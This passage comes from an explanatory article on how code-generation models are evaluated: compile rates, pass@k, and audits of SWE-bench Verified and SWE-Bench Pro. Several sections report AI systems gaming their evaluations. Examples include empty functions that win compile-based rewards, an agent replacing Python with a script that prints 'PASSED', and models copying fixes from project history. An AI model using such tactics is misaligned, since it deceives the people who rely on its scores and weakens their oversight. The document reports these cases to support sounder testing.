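JavaScript's last place is harder to explain. A JavaScript syntax check would have been about as lenient as a Python one, so either GPT-4o made more syntax errors in JavaScript or the researchers ran the snippets. If they ran them in Node.js, any snippet that refers to `document`, the object that represents a web page, would crash, because `document` exists only in a browser.

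A fairer comparison would apply the same two checks to every language. The first would only parse the file. The second would also look for undefined names and missing libraries, which separate tools can do for Python and JavaScript. If JavaScript came last only on the second check, syntax errors would not explain its ranking.

### Compiling alone, compiling with a caller and running correctly

A function can pass even a strict compiler and still be useless to the program around it. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee et al., 2026), a survey of methods for recovering source code from compiled programs, separates three rates: the share of recovered functions that compile alone, the share that compile together with the code that calls them, and the share that also give the right outputs.

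Suppose the original function takes a list of prices and the length of the list, but the model's version takes only the list. The new function compiles on its own, but it doesn't compile together with the calling code, which still passes two values.

Each rate can be no higher than the one before it. A function can't give the right outputs to its caller unless the two compile together, and they can't compile together if the function contains a compile error. This assumes that the first check supplies the same type definitions as the second. Otherwise, a sound function could fail the first check because it lacks a definition that its caller would provide.

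Although the compile rate is an upper limit on the share of functions that run correctly, a method with a higher compile rate can still produce fewer correct functions. Kohli and colleagues tested eight recovery methods on 500 C functions, each compiled in 90 different ways. SK2Decompile's functions compiled with their callers 53 percent of the time and ran correctly 33 percent of the time. The figures for FidelityGPT were 47 and 35 percent.

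The gap between compiling and running correctly can be much wider in other languages. In a code-recovery task, 94 percent of the C++ results compiled, as did 68 percent of those in Rust, which has unusually strict compile-time rules. But only 1 to 13 percent ran correctly in the five languages other than C, compared with 47 percent in C. Most of the C++ and Rust functions had the wrong inputs or outputs, so the test program couldn't call them. Kohli and colleagues describe the compile rates as the share of functions that compiled together with a calling program. That seems inconsistent with most of the functions being impossible to call, so the rates are better read as the share that compiled on their own.

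When the models instead had to turn the same non-C programs into C, 4 to 36 percent of the results compiled on the first attempt, but nearly all of those passed the tests. A low compile rate can therefore come with more correct code than a high one.

### A perfect rate from an empty function

The easiest way to get a perfect compile rate is to write code that does nothing:

```java
class Example {
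    static void run() {
    }
}
```

Javac compiles this without any libraries. A model that returned it for all 615 attack patterns would have a compile rate of 100 percent, higher than GPT-4o's, without illustrating any of them. A model can also raise its rate less obviously by replacing the difficult part of a program with a comment.

This matters most when developers reward a model during training for writing code that compiles. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model training on programming problems gets 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if it passes every test. An empty function would get 0.5 points every time. A real attempt that compiles with probability c and passes with probability p gets 0.5c + 3p on average. If c is 70 percent, the reward favours the empty function whenever p is below 5 percent.

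### Compile rates beside test results

Nogueira and colleagues report compile failures and test results for the same programs. The table below gives their results for three of the models. "Tests passed" is the average share of unit tests that a program passed.

| Model | Language | Compiled | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Python | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Java | 98% | 69% |
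| GPT-4.1-mini | Rust | 94% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python | 99% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Java | 93% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Rust | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Python | 99% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Java | 82% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Rust | 58% | 24% |

The compile rate doesn't help compare these models in Python, because all three are at 99 or 100 percent while their test results range from 36 to 70 percent. It can also mislead in Java, where code from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B compiles 11 percentage points more often than code from Qwen2.5 14B but passes only 1 point more of the tests.

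In Rust, compile failures seem to account for nearly all of the drop in test results. Among programs that compiled, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed about 36 percent of tests in both Rust and Python, and GPT-4.1-mini passed about 70 percent in both. The Rust programs that failed to compile would probably pass fewer tests than these even if they were repaired, because compile failures are more common on hard problems. Across all five languages, Qwen2.5 14B's compile failures rose from 13 percent on the easiest problems to 39 percent on the hardest.

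### Compiler feedback

A common way to raise the compile rate is to send the compiler's error messages back to the model and ask for a new version. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this when translating COBOL into C, repeating the step a fixed number of times and keeping the version with the fewest compile errors. The error count is a rough guide, because a single syntax error can stop a compiler before it checks the rest, and one missing definition can produce dozens of messages.

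Nogueira and colleagues gave their models two rounds of feedback. In Rust, compile failures fell by 8 percentage points and the share of programs that passed every test rose by 6. Averaged over the five languages, compile failures fell by 4 points and the share that passed every test rose by 5. Not all of the improvement is due to compiler feedback, since the models were also told about crashes, timeouts and failed tests.

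Kohli and colleagues used only compiler messages. One round increased the number of recovered C functions that compiled with their callers by 32 percent and the number that ran correctly by about 26 percent. The code became harder to read because the model added defensive code to satisfy the compiler.

The same feedback helped far less with other languages. It raised the compile rates for C++, Go, Rust and Fortran to between 94 and 100 percent, but correct results rose from 7 to 16 percent in Go and by only 1 point in Rust. The compiler couldn't report the wrong inputs and outputs because each function was valid by itself. Kohli and colleagues therefore recommend including the calling code in the check, so that a mismatch produces an error message the model can act on.

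Feedback can also arrive before the model finishes. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, developed a way to do this for Rust. In this simplified version of their example, a program removes a four-letter tag from the start of a message:

```rust
let tag = &message[..4];
message.drain(..4);
let urgent = tag == "HIGH";
```

The first line borrows the tag instead of copying it, so `tag` refers to text still stored in the message. The second line deletes that text, and the third tries to read it. Rust forbids changing a value while something borrowed from it is still in use, so the compiler rejects the program. Making `tag` a separate copy fixes the error.

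An ordinary compiler can't give useful feedback on an unfinished program, because most of the errors would come from the missing code. The new method temporarily completes the program by closing open brackets and inserting placeholders of the right type. It then runs the normal Rust compiler and passes any real error back to the model, which can revise its code.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on translating C into Rust and on using recently changed libraries. For most combinations of model and task, feedback during generation led to fewer compile errors and better test results than feedback on finished code.

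### Type-constrained generation

Type-constrained generation prevents errors instead of reporting them. Before adding each token, the software checks whether the code with that token could still become a valid, correctly typed program. If it couldn't, the software discards the token and tries another. This requires control over how the model picks tokens, which companies usually don't give to outside users. It also requires a checker for unfinished programs, which is impractical to write for a language as complex as Rust.

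*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) introduced such a checker for TypeScript. The checker cut compile errors by 75.3 percent on HumanEval and 52.1 percent on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Test results improved for every model.

Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same six models and got a different result. They ran each model ten times on HumanEval at each of three temperatures. For weaker models, the constraints often raised the compile rate without making more programs correct. At temperature 0.5, CodeLlama 34B's compile rate rose from 93.3 to 95.2 percent, while the share of programs that passed all tests fell from 49.9 to 45.0 percent. At temperature 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B's compile rate fell from 98.1 to 90.9 percent and its pass rate fell from 82.3 to 72.3 percent.

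They trace the losses to valid code that the checker wrongly rejects. For example, TypeScript allows a function to call another that appears later in the file, but the checker doesn't. A model that would normally write such a call has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability, and may then produce rambling output until it reaches the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. An unfinished program fails the tests, and often doesn't compile either.

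The constraints helped when the checker accepted all valid code. In a separate experiment that constrained only syntax, such a checker increased the number of correct programs by 2.5 percent for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54 percent for one with 2 billion. Checkers that rejected some valid code led to up to 97 percent fewer correct programs than the one that accepted all of it.

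## Running tests and computing pass@k

A function that averages the wrong orders can still compile, so someone has to run it on inputs with known answers to detect the error.

### How a test suite grades code

A test suite is a set of unit tests for the same task. Under the usual rule, a generation passes only if it passes every test, and the model never sees the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied this rule in HumanEval, which has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. For each problem, the model receives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and writes the rest of the function.

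Generated code could delete files or contact other machines, so Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with almost no network access. Testers also need a time limit, because a faulty program may never stop, and the limit affects the score. On the hardest problems in APPS, where the limit was 3 seconds, the model Codex solved 3.2 percent within 1,000 attempts. The figure would have been 5.9 percent if programs that ran out of time on some tests but failed no others had counted as correct.

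SWE-bench and its offshoots use two groups of tests to check a change to an existing project. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the reported issue. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which would show that the change broke nothing those tests cover. Both groups usually come from the project itself, and its developers wrote or edited the first group to check their own fix.

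Passing a test shows directly only that the code works on the inputs tested. If a function correctly averages the orders over £100 when given 50, 150 and 250, it will probably handle 151 too, since nothing in the task makes 151 special. But the test doesn't check whether the function wrongly includes an order of exactly £100. Random inputs often miss such faults. If a fault affects 1 percent of inputs, ten random tests will miss it about 90 percent of the time, so testers deliberately include boundary values, empty lists and other awkward cases.

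### Deriving pass@k

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, call pass@k the standard automatic measure of whether generated code works. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generations for a task passes all the tests. If each generation passes with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

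The tester doesn't know p, so pass@k has to be estimated. Generating exactly k programs per task and recording whether any passes gives a noisy estimate, because each task yields only a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per task and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Suppose c of the n programs pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs from n, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures. The share of choices with at least one passing program is therefore

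$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. Any particular group of k programs fails entirely with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction in the formula is the share of groups that fail entirely, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ.

With n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five samples, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917.

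One shortcut is to substitute the observed pass rate of 3/10 for p, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. This is equivalent to drawing five of the ten programs with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. If each program has a one-half chance of passing and the tester generates two programs to estimate pass@2, the true value is 0.75. Neither program passes a quarter of the time, one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a developer who used the shortcut could get a better score just by generating more programs.

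C(n, k) becomes very large when n is 200, so software computes the fraction as a product of c terms, (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 1/12, the same as 21/252. If fewer than k programs failed, every group of k contains a success, so the estimate is 1.

A benchmark's pass@k score is the average of its tasks' pass@k estimates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against averaging the tasks' pass rates before applying the formula. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its pass@5 is 100 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second, for an average of 50 percent. Its average pass rate is also 50 percent, but putting that into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 97 percent.

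### At least one pass or all passes

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service tasks for agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one. The estimate for one task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt passes. The table compares the measures for a task with 3 passes in 10 attempts.

| k | At least one passes | At least one passes (shortcut) | All pass |
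|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.510 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.657 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0 |

Pass@1 is the relevant number for a user who asks once and sees one answer, and pass@k and the all-pass measure are equal when k is 1. If the same request arrives many times and every answer has to work, the all-pass measure is more informative. Pass@k with a larger k suits a system that can generate many programs and recognise a good one.

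It can be difficult to recognise a correct program among many attempts. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs for each HumanEval problem with a version of Codex, and at least one was correct for 77.5 percent of the problems. When they had to choose one program without running the tests, their best method was to pick the one with the highest average probability per token under the model. This solved 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 37.7 percent for a single attempt.

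Visible tests help much more. Problems in APPS come with three worked examples, which a system can run as tests before submitting a program. On the introductory problems, a single attempt by Codex succeeded 4 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs for each problem and kept only those that passed the three examples, a program drawn from the remainder succeeded 23 percent of the time. That is close to the best possible result, since at least one of the 1,000 programs was correct for only 25 percent of the problems.

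The best temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, and varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A model's published pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore have been measured at different temperatures.

The gap between the measures is narrower for more consistent models. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran models on SWE-bench Verified, the gap was narrower for Devstral-2 than for DeepSWE-preview. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of issues on a typical attempt, 76.2 percent at least once in five attempts and 49.1 percent in all five.

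Both estimates become unreliable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, which has a pass@8 of 100 percent and an all-pass score of 2.2 percent for the same k. One more success would have raised the second figure to 20 percent, so ten trials are too few to estimate reliably how often eight in a row will succeed.

### Accepting wrong code and rejecting right code

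All of these formulas depend on accurate test results, but a test suite that is too weak accepts incorrect code, and one that is too strict rejects correct code.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a weak test suite from HumanEval. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that removes duplicates but doesn't preserve order. Small sets such as 2, 3, 4 happen to come out in order, so the function passed every test. If both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

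*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes an over-strict test in SWE-bench Verified. Django, a Python framework for building websites, had a date field that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The only request in the issue report was to stop the crash, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably have fixed the crash by returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

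Over-strict tests are harder to identify than weak ones. One wrong program that passes proves that a suite is weak, but a program that fails may simply be wrong, so someone has to compare it with the specification, which is often informal.

Wrongly accepted programs raise a model's score, and wrongly rejected ones lower it. If a suite accepts a share a of wrong programs and rejects a share r of right ones, a model that solves a share s of tasks will score s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates of both errors for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer changes to real projects. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5 percent of wrong solutions and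 rejected 24 percent of right ones.

At those rates, a model that solves 20 percent of tasks would score 22 percent, because the errors nearly cancel. A model that solves 80 percent would score only 62.5 percent, and a perfect one would score 76 percent. Over-strict tests therefore matter more as models improve. Datacurve reported rates of 0.3 and 1.1 percent for its own benchmark, but it had an obvious interest in the comparison.

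### EvalPlus and the effect of more tests

Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 how much weak tests had inflated HumanEval scores. Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. (Their starting figure is higher than 7.7 because four problems check more than 100 random inputs each.)

EvalPlus first collects about 30 inputs per problem by showing ChatGPT the reference solution, a program meant to be correct, and asking for inputs that might expose mistakes. It then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. The expected answer for each input is whatever the reference solution returns. For about half of the problems, the researchers also wrote conditions such as "n must be positive", so that no program would fail on an input the task was not meant to cover.

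Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent and ChatGPT's from 73.2 to 63.4 percent. Some rankings also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama had tied with ChatGPT and Phind-CodeLlama had scored slightly lower, but both open models now scored higher than ChatGPT. They led by only two and six problems out of 164, respectively, which could be due to chance.

Eighteen of the reference solutions also had defects. One was supposed to check dates, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject December 31, 1999. None of the original tests caught this. EvalPlus would have copied such mistakes into its expected answers, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 solutions first.

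Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. GPT-4 scored 78.0 percent on a selection averaging 16 tests per problem, close to its 76.2 percent on the full set. The most useful tests were those that had caught other models' mistakes. Tests chosen only to run every branch of the reference solution missed more errors, and GPT-4 scored 86.0 percent on them, because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault.

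Stronger tests also lower scores on whole projects. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, which added tests to SWE-bench Verified. Among the top 30 entries, about 20 percent of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, and every entry changed rank.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove bad tests. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed. By early 2026, progress on these had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. The remaining failures could have been due to the models or to the tasks.

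On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which reports a review of the 138 problems in the benchmark that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

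In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one issue in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was a request to show type information in diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so a solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task in SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

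OpenAI picked the 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That share is 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were all impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect model would score about 84 percent, only 3 points above the record at the time.

In the audit, OpenAI also looked for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's tasks or answers. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the fixes are online, and many model developers train on such projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the official fix and could vary its approach to elicit what the other model had memorized. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5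 hadn't revealed the answer.

For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Given one line of an issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the correct change, including the name of the function to edit. Gemini recited the description and the fix from the task's identifier alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, or how much this raised their scores.

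Contamination and over-strict tests reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the official fix can meet requirements that the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting named `edit_only`, though the description did not give that name, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1. On tasks like this, a contaminated model can outscore a model that is better at programming but has never seen the fix. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

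### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task adds a list of requirements to the issue description to reduce the problem of hidden requirements.

Criticism began the day after OpenAI's recommendation, with *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, in which weak tests were the most common fault. One task required a wrong answer. Its test applied an operator meaning "is not one of" to the number 3 and a list that did not contain it. The operator should have returned true, but the test expected false because it was copied from a version of the project that still had the bug.

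OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed four and a half months later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates it to July 8, 2026. By then, the best score on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. At Datacurve's error rates, a perfect model would score only 76 percent, so either those rates don't hold for all 731 tasks or some models were passing with outside help.

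An automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two reviews followed. In one, coding agents explored each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30 percent and retracted its recommendation.

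The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, weak tests and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers found in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

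OpenAI had something to gain from dropping SWE-Bench Pro. Its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on it, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June, because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history instead of solving the task.

### Replies and later audits

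The benchmark's makers responded in October 2026 with a revised version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so about two-thirds needed some change. Just over half of these changes concerned the grading software or its environment. Another 141 tasks had tests that depended on something the instructions didn't state, and 34 had weak tests.

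Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the suspected faults. They left the tests almost untouched and usually added the missing requirement to the instructions. For each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix wrote a solution using only the new instructions. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if that solution passed the tests.

They also stopped models from cheating. One leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks without access to the site. The old grader ran inside the agent's own environment, where an agent could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. The new grader applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project.

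Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the remaining 642 tasks and the weakest of the 11 systems solves 87.2 percent, so the repaired benchmark can hardly separate the best models. The tasks are also easier than real requests, which seldom spell out every tested detail as these instructions do. Some faults were found when Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 failed a task, so the repairs may have helped those two models more than others.

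In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to check whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified and the original SWE-Bench Pro would accept every reasonable fix. The models received only each task's specification and tests. They flagged the tests as over-strict in 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. On tasks that people had already reviewed, the models caught 89 percent of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones.

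To test the flags on SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed. Of these, 61 percent passed. Some of these passes are probably false, because loosening also lets wrong code through. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of failed solutions passed. The difference between the two rates still suggests that many of the rejected solutions were correct.

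A third method relies on examples instead of opinions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train agents, and counted a test as over-strict only after running an alternative fix that the test wrongly rejected. By this standard, 1,091 tasks were faulty, although the two model families used as reviewers disagreed about 128 of them.

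Newer benchmarks also have faults. *Veritas* (2026) examined the graders of three, including DeepSWE, and ran a counterexample to confirm each suspected fault. Of the 158 confirmed faults, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One grader for a genetics task measured precision, the share of reported genes that are correct, but left incorrect genes out of the calculation, so wrong answers didn't lower the score.

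DeepSWE is designed to avoid the problems of reused tests. As Epoch AI describes it, Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the solutions are less likely to end up in training data. Its hand-written tests check what the program does, not how the code is written. New tasks still need audits, though. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

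### When no test can decide

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that measures such as pass@k only work for code that can run. Even when code runs, tests can't check some requirements, such as whether a snippet in the attack-pattern study illustrates its attack clearly. A test written for one snippet would also reject others that illustrate the same attack differently.

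Pass@k requires only a yes-or-no judgment of each generation, which a person can make. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write descriptions of existing code. They had no automatic way to grade the descriptions, so they read 1,640 of them, ten per problem, and accepted those that specified the code accurately and completely. The model's pass@1 was 20.3 percent and its pass@10 was 46.5 percent. In the attack-pattern study, yes-or-no ratings of all five generations for a pattern could give a pass@5 in the same way, but a reader who sees only one example would care about pass@1.

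### Partial credit

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a program scores zero whether it fails one test in a hundred or never starts. As Nogueira and colleagues point out, pass@k doesn't measure how close a failed program came to passing. The simplest alternative is the share of tests passed.

Suppose the function that averages orders over £100 has three tests: one with ordinary orders, one with no large orders and one with an order of exactly £100. The version that wrongly includes £100 passes two of them, and a function that always returns 0 passes one. Partial credit ranks the two in the right order, but a third of the marks is generous for a function that computes nothing. The score also depends on how many tests cover each feature, since five near-identical tests of one feature count five times.

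Chen and colleagues avoided partial credit for these problems. The APPS paper had reported partial scores, but only because full solutions were so rare that a strict score was too noisy to compare models.

Partial credit is more useful on very long tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a whole program, sometimes as large as the database SQLite, from a copy it can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version with 50 tasks, reports both the share of tasks on which every test passes and the average share of tests passed. The average distinguishes agents that make some progress from agents that make none.

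Weights can keep minor successes from hiding a serious failure. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution earns points for each item it passes on a weighted list, but scores zero if it fails any item marked essential.

Checkpoints give partial credit by stage instead of by input. Szych and Schwerk's seven tests on intermediate results could show whether a program had gone wrong when comparing the DNA sequences or only when building the tree. But when each stage uses the output of the previous one, a single early mistake can make the program fail every later checkpoint. A tester can prevent this by giving each stage a correct input, if the specification fixes the format of the data passed between stages.

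## Rating relevance to the specification by hand

A person rating code for relevance to its specification can consider requirements that no test covers and give credit to code that would fail every test.

Relevance is different from correctness. Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, give the example of a request to remove the `None` values from a Python dictionary. One snippet keeps only the entries whose value Python treats as true. This removes `None` but also zeros and empty strings, so the idea is right but the code has a bug. Another snippet, `list(d.values())`, runs without error but lists every value, including `None`, so it performs a different task. Both would fail a proper test, but a programmer could fix the first with a few keystrokes and would have to replace the second.

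### One label, a graded scale or a checklist

Suppose the specification reads: "Find the customers who last ordered more than 90 days ago, leave out anyone who has opted out of marketing, and return the email addresses of the rest, longest absence first." It contains four requirements: the 90-day limit, the opt-outs, the addresses and the order. A model produces this:

```python
def lapsed_customers(customers, today):
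    lapsed = [c for c in customers if (today - c.last_order).days > 90]
    lapsed.sort(key=lambda c: c.last_order)
    return [c.email for c in lapsed]
```

The code runs and meets every requirement except the one about opt-outs. A second generation attempts all four requirements but crashes because it misspells a field name. A third runs but returns the address of every customer who hasn't opted out, in alphabetical order. A fairly strict rater might judge the three as follows.

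| Snippet | Single label | Scale from 0 to 4 | 90 days | Opt-outs | Addresses | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells a field name | Relevant | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores the opt-outs | Not relevant | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lists all who haven't opted out | Not relevant | 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The single label is quick, but it puts a snippet that needs one more condition in the same category as one that needs mostly new code. A more lenient rater would mark the snippet without the opt-outs as relevant, and then nobody could tell from the label that the code would email people who asked not to be emailed. The label also doesn't show whether the same error recurs. If 10 of 30 snippets are "not relevant", the model may have made ten different errors or omitted the opt-outs ten times. One extra sentence in the prompt might fix the repeated omission.

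The scores in the table follow the scale that Evtikhiev and colleagues gave their raters. A 0 means the snippet is irrelevant, 1 means it has something useful but writing the code from scratch would be easier, 2 means it needs significant changes, 3 means it needs slight changes, and 4 means it solves the problem. Written descriptions like these are called anchors, and without them one rater's 3 may be another's 4. These anchors measure how much work remains, so the crash and the missing opt-outs both get 3, although only the missing opt-outs could do harm unnoticed.

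The checklist shows which requirements each snippet misses. As with partial credit for tests, it needs weights or essential items, so that the opt-outs count for more than the order. It also takes longer, because rating 180 snippets on four requirements each means 720 judgments instead of 180. Someone also has to write the list, preferably before seeing any code, and decide details such as whether a customer who has never ordered counts as lapsed.

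Language models can help write the criteria that raters use. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model drafted a list of criteria for judging repairs to each of 50 bugs, and six of the researchers then refined every draft. Raters used the refined lists to label repairs as valid or not, first independently and then after discussing their disagreements.

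### Results from graded ratings

Evtikhiev and colleagues used their scale to compare five models on CoNaLa, a set of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow that mostly have one-line Python answers. The raters were software developers, 16 according to the paper's methods section and 12 according to its introduction. Each generated snippet received about 4.5 ratings on average. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 100, the models scored 9, 27, 35, 40 and 60. Codex scored highest, and all the differences were statistically significant.

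A score of 60 corresponds to 2.4 on the original scale. That could mean most snippets needed moderate changes, or that 60 percent were perfect and the rest useless. A user would care which it was, so a report should give the number of snippets at each score as well as the average.

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated relevance from other kinds of quality. They collected 450 responses from 12 models on three tasks: writing code, translating it between languages and summarising it. Two raters scored each response from 1 to 5, first for how well it fitted the instruction and then for its own quality, such as readability. They then gave an overall score, which didn't have to be the average of the other two. Scoring relevance first makes raters less likely to rate code as relevant just because it is neat. The two raters' overall scores for generated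 code had a correlation of about 0.80.

### The labels in the attack-pattern study

Shahzad and colleagues used a single label. Three of their four raters marked all 180 snippets, 60 in each language, as relevant. The fourth rejected 15, of which 5 were in Java, 6 in Python and 4 in JavaScript.

The relevance rate depends on how one combines the raters' labels. A majority vote gives 100 percent, averaging all the labels gives 97.9 percent, and counting only snippets that all four raters accepted gives 91.7 percent. Shahzad and colleagues report totals without reasons, so the 15 rejections could have come from an overly strict rater or from the only one who read closely. The four raters could probably have settled the question by discussing those 15 snippets for an hour or two.

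The labels are harder to interpret because raters were instructed to give one answer covering coherence, logical validity and accuracy in representing the attack. That answer also covered both the code and the description of it that GPT-4o had written in the same response. If good code came with a misleading description, one rater might say yes because of the code and another no because of the description.

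A single answer about relevance has to cover several questions, as GPT-4o's example for "Embedding Scripts within Scripts" shows. Running an unchecked file is a real weakness, but the harmful script is the whole file and isn't hidden inside another script, so raters could reasonably disagree about whether the example shows this attack. Comments in the code name four security weaknesses, but according to the description, two of them are not "explicitly shown in the code". With a checklist, raters could judge separately whether the code contains a weakness, whether an attacker could exploit it, whether it shows this attack instead of a similar one, and whether the description is accurate.

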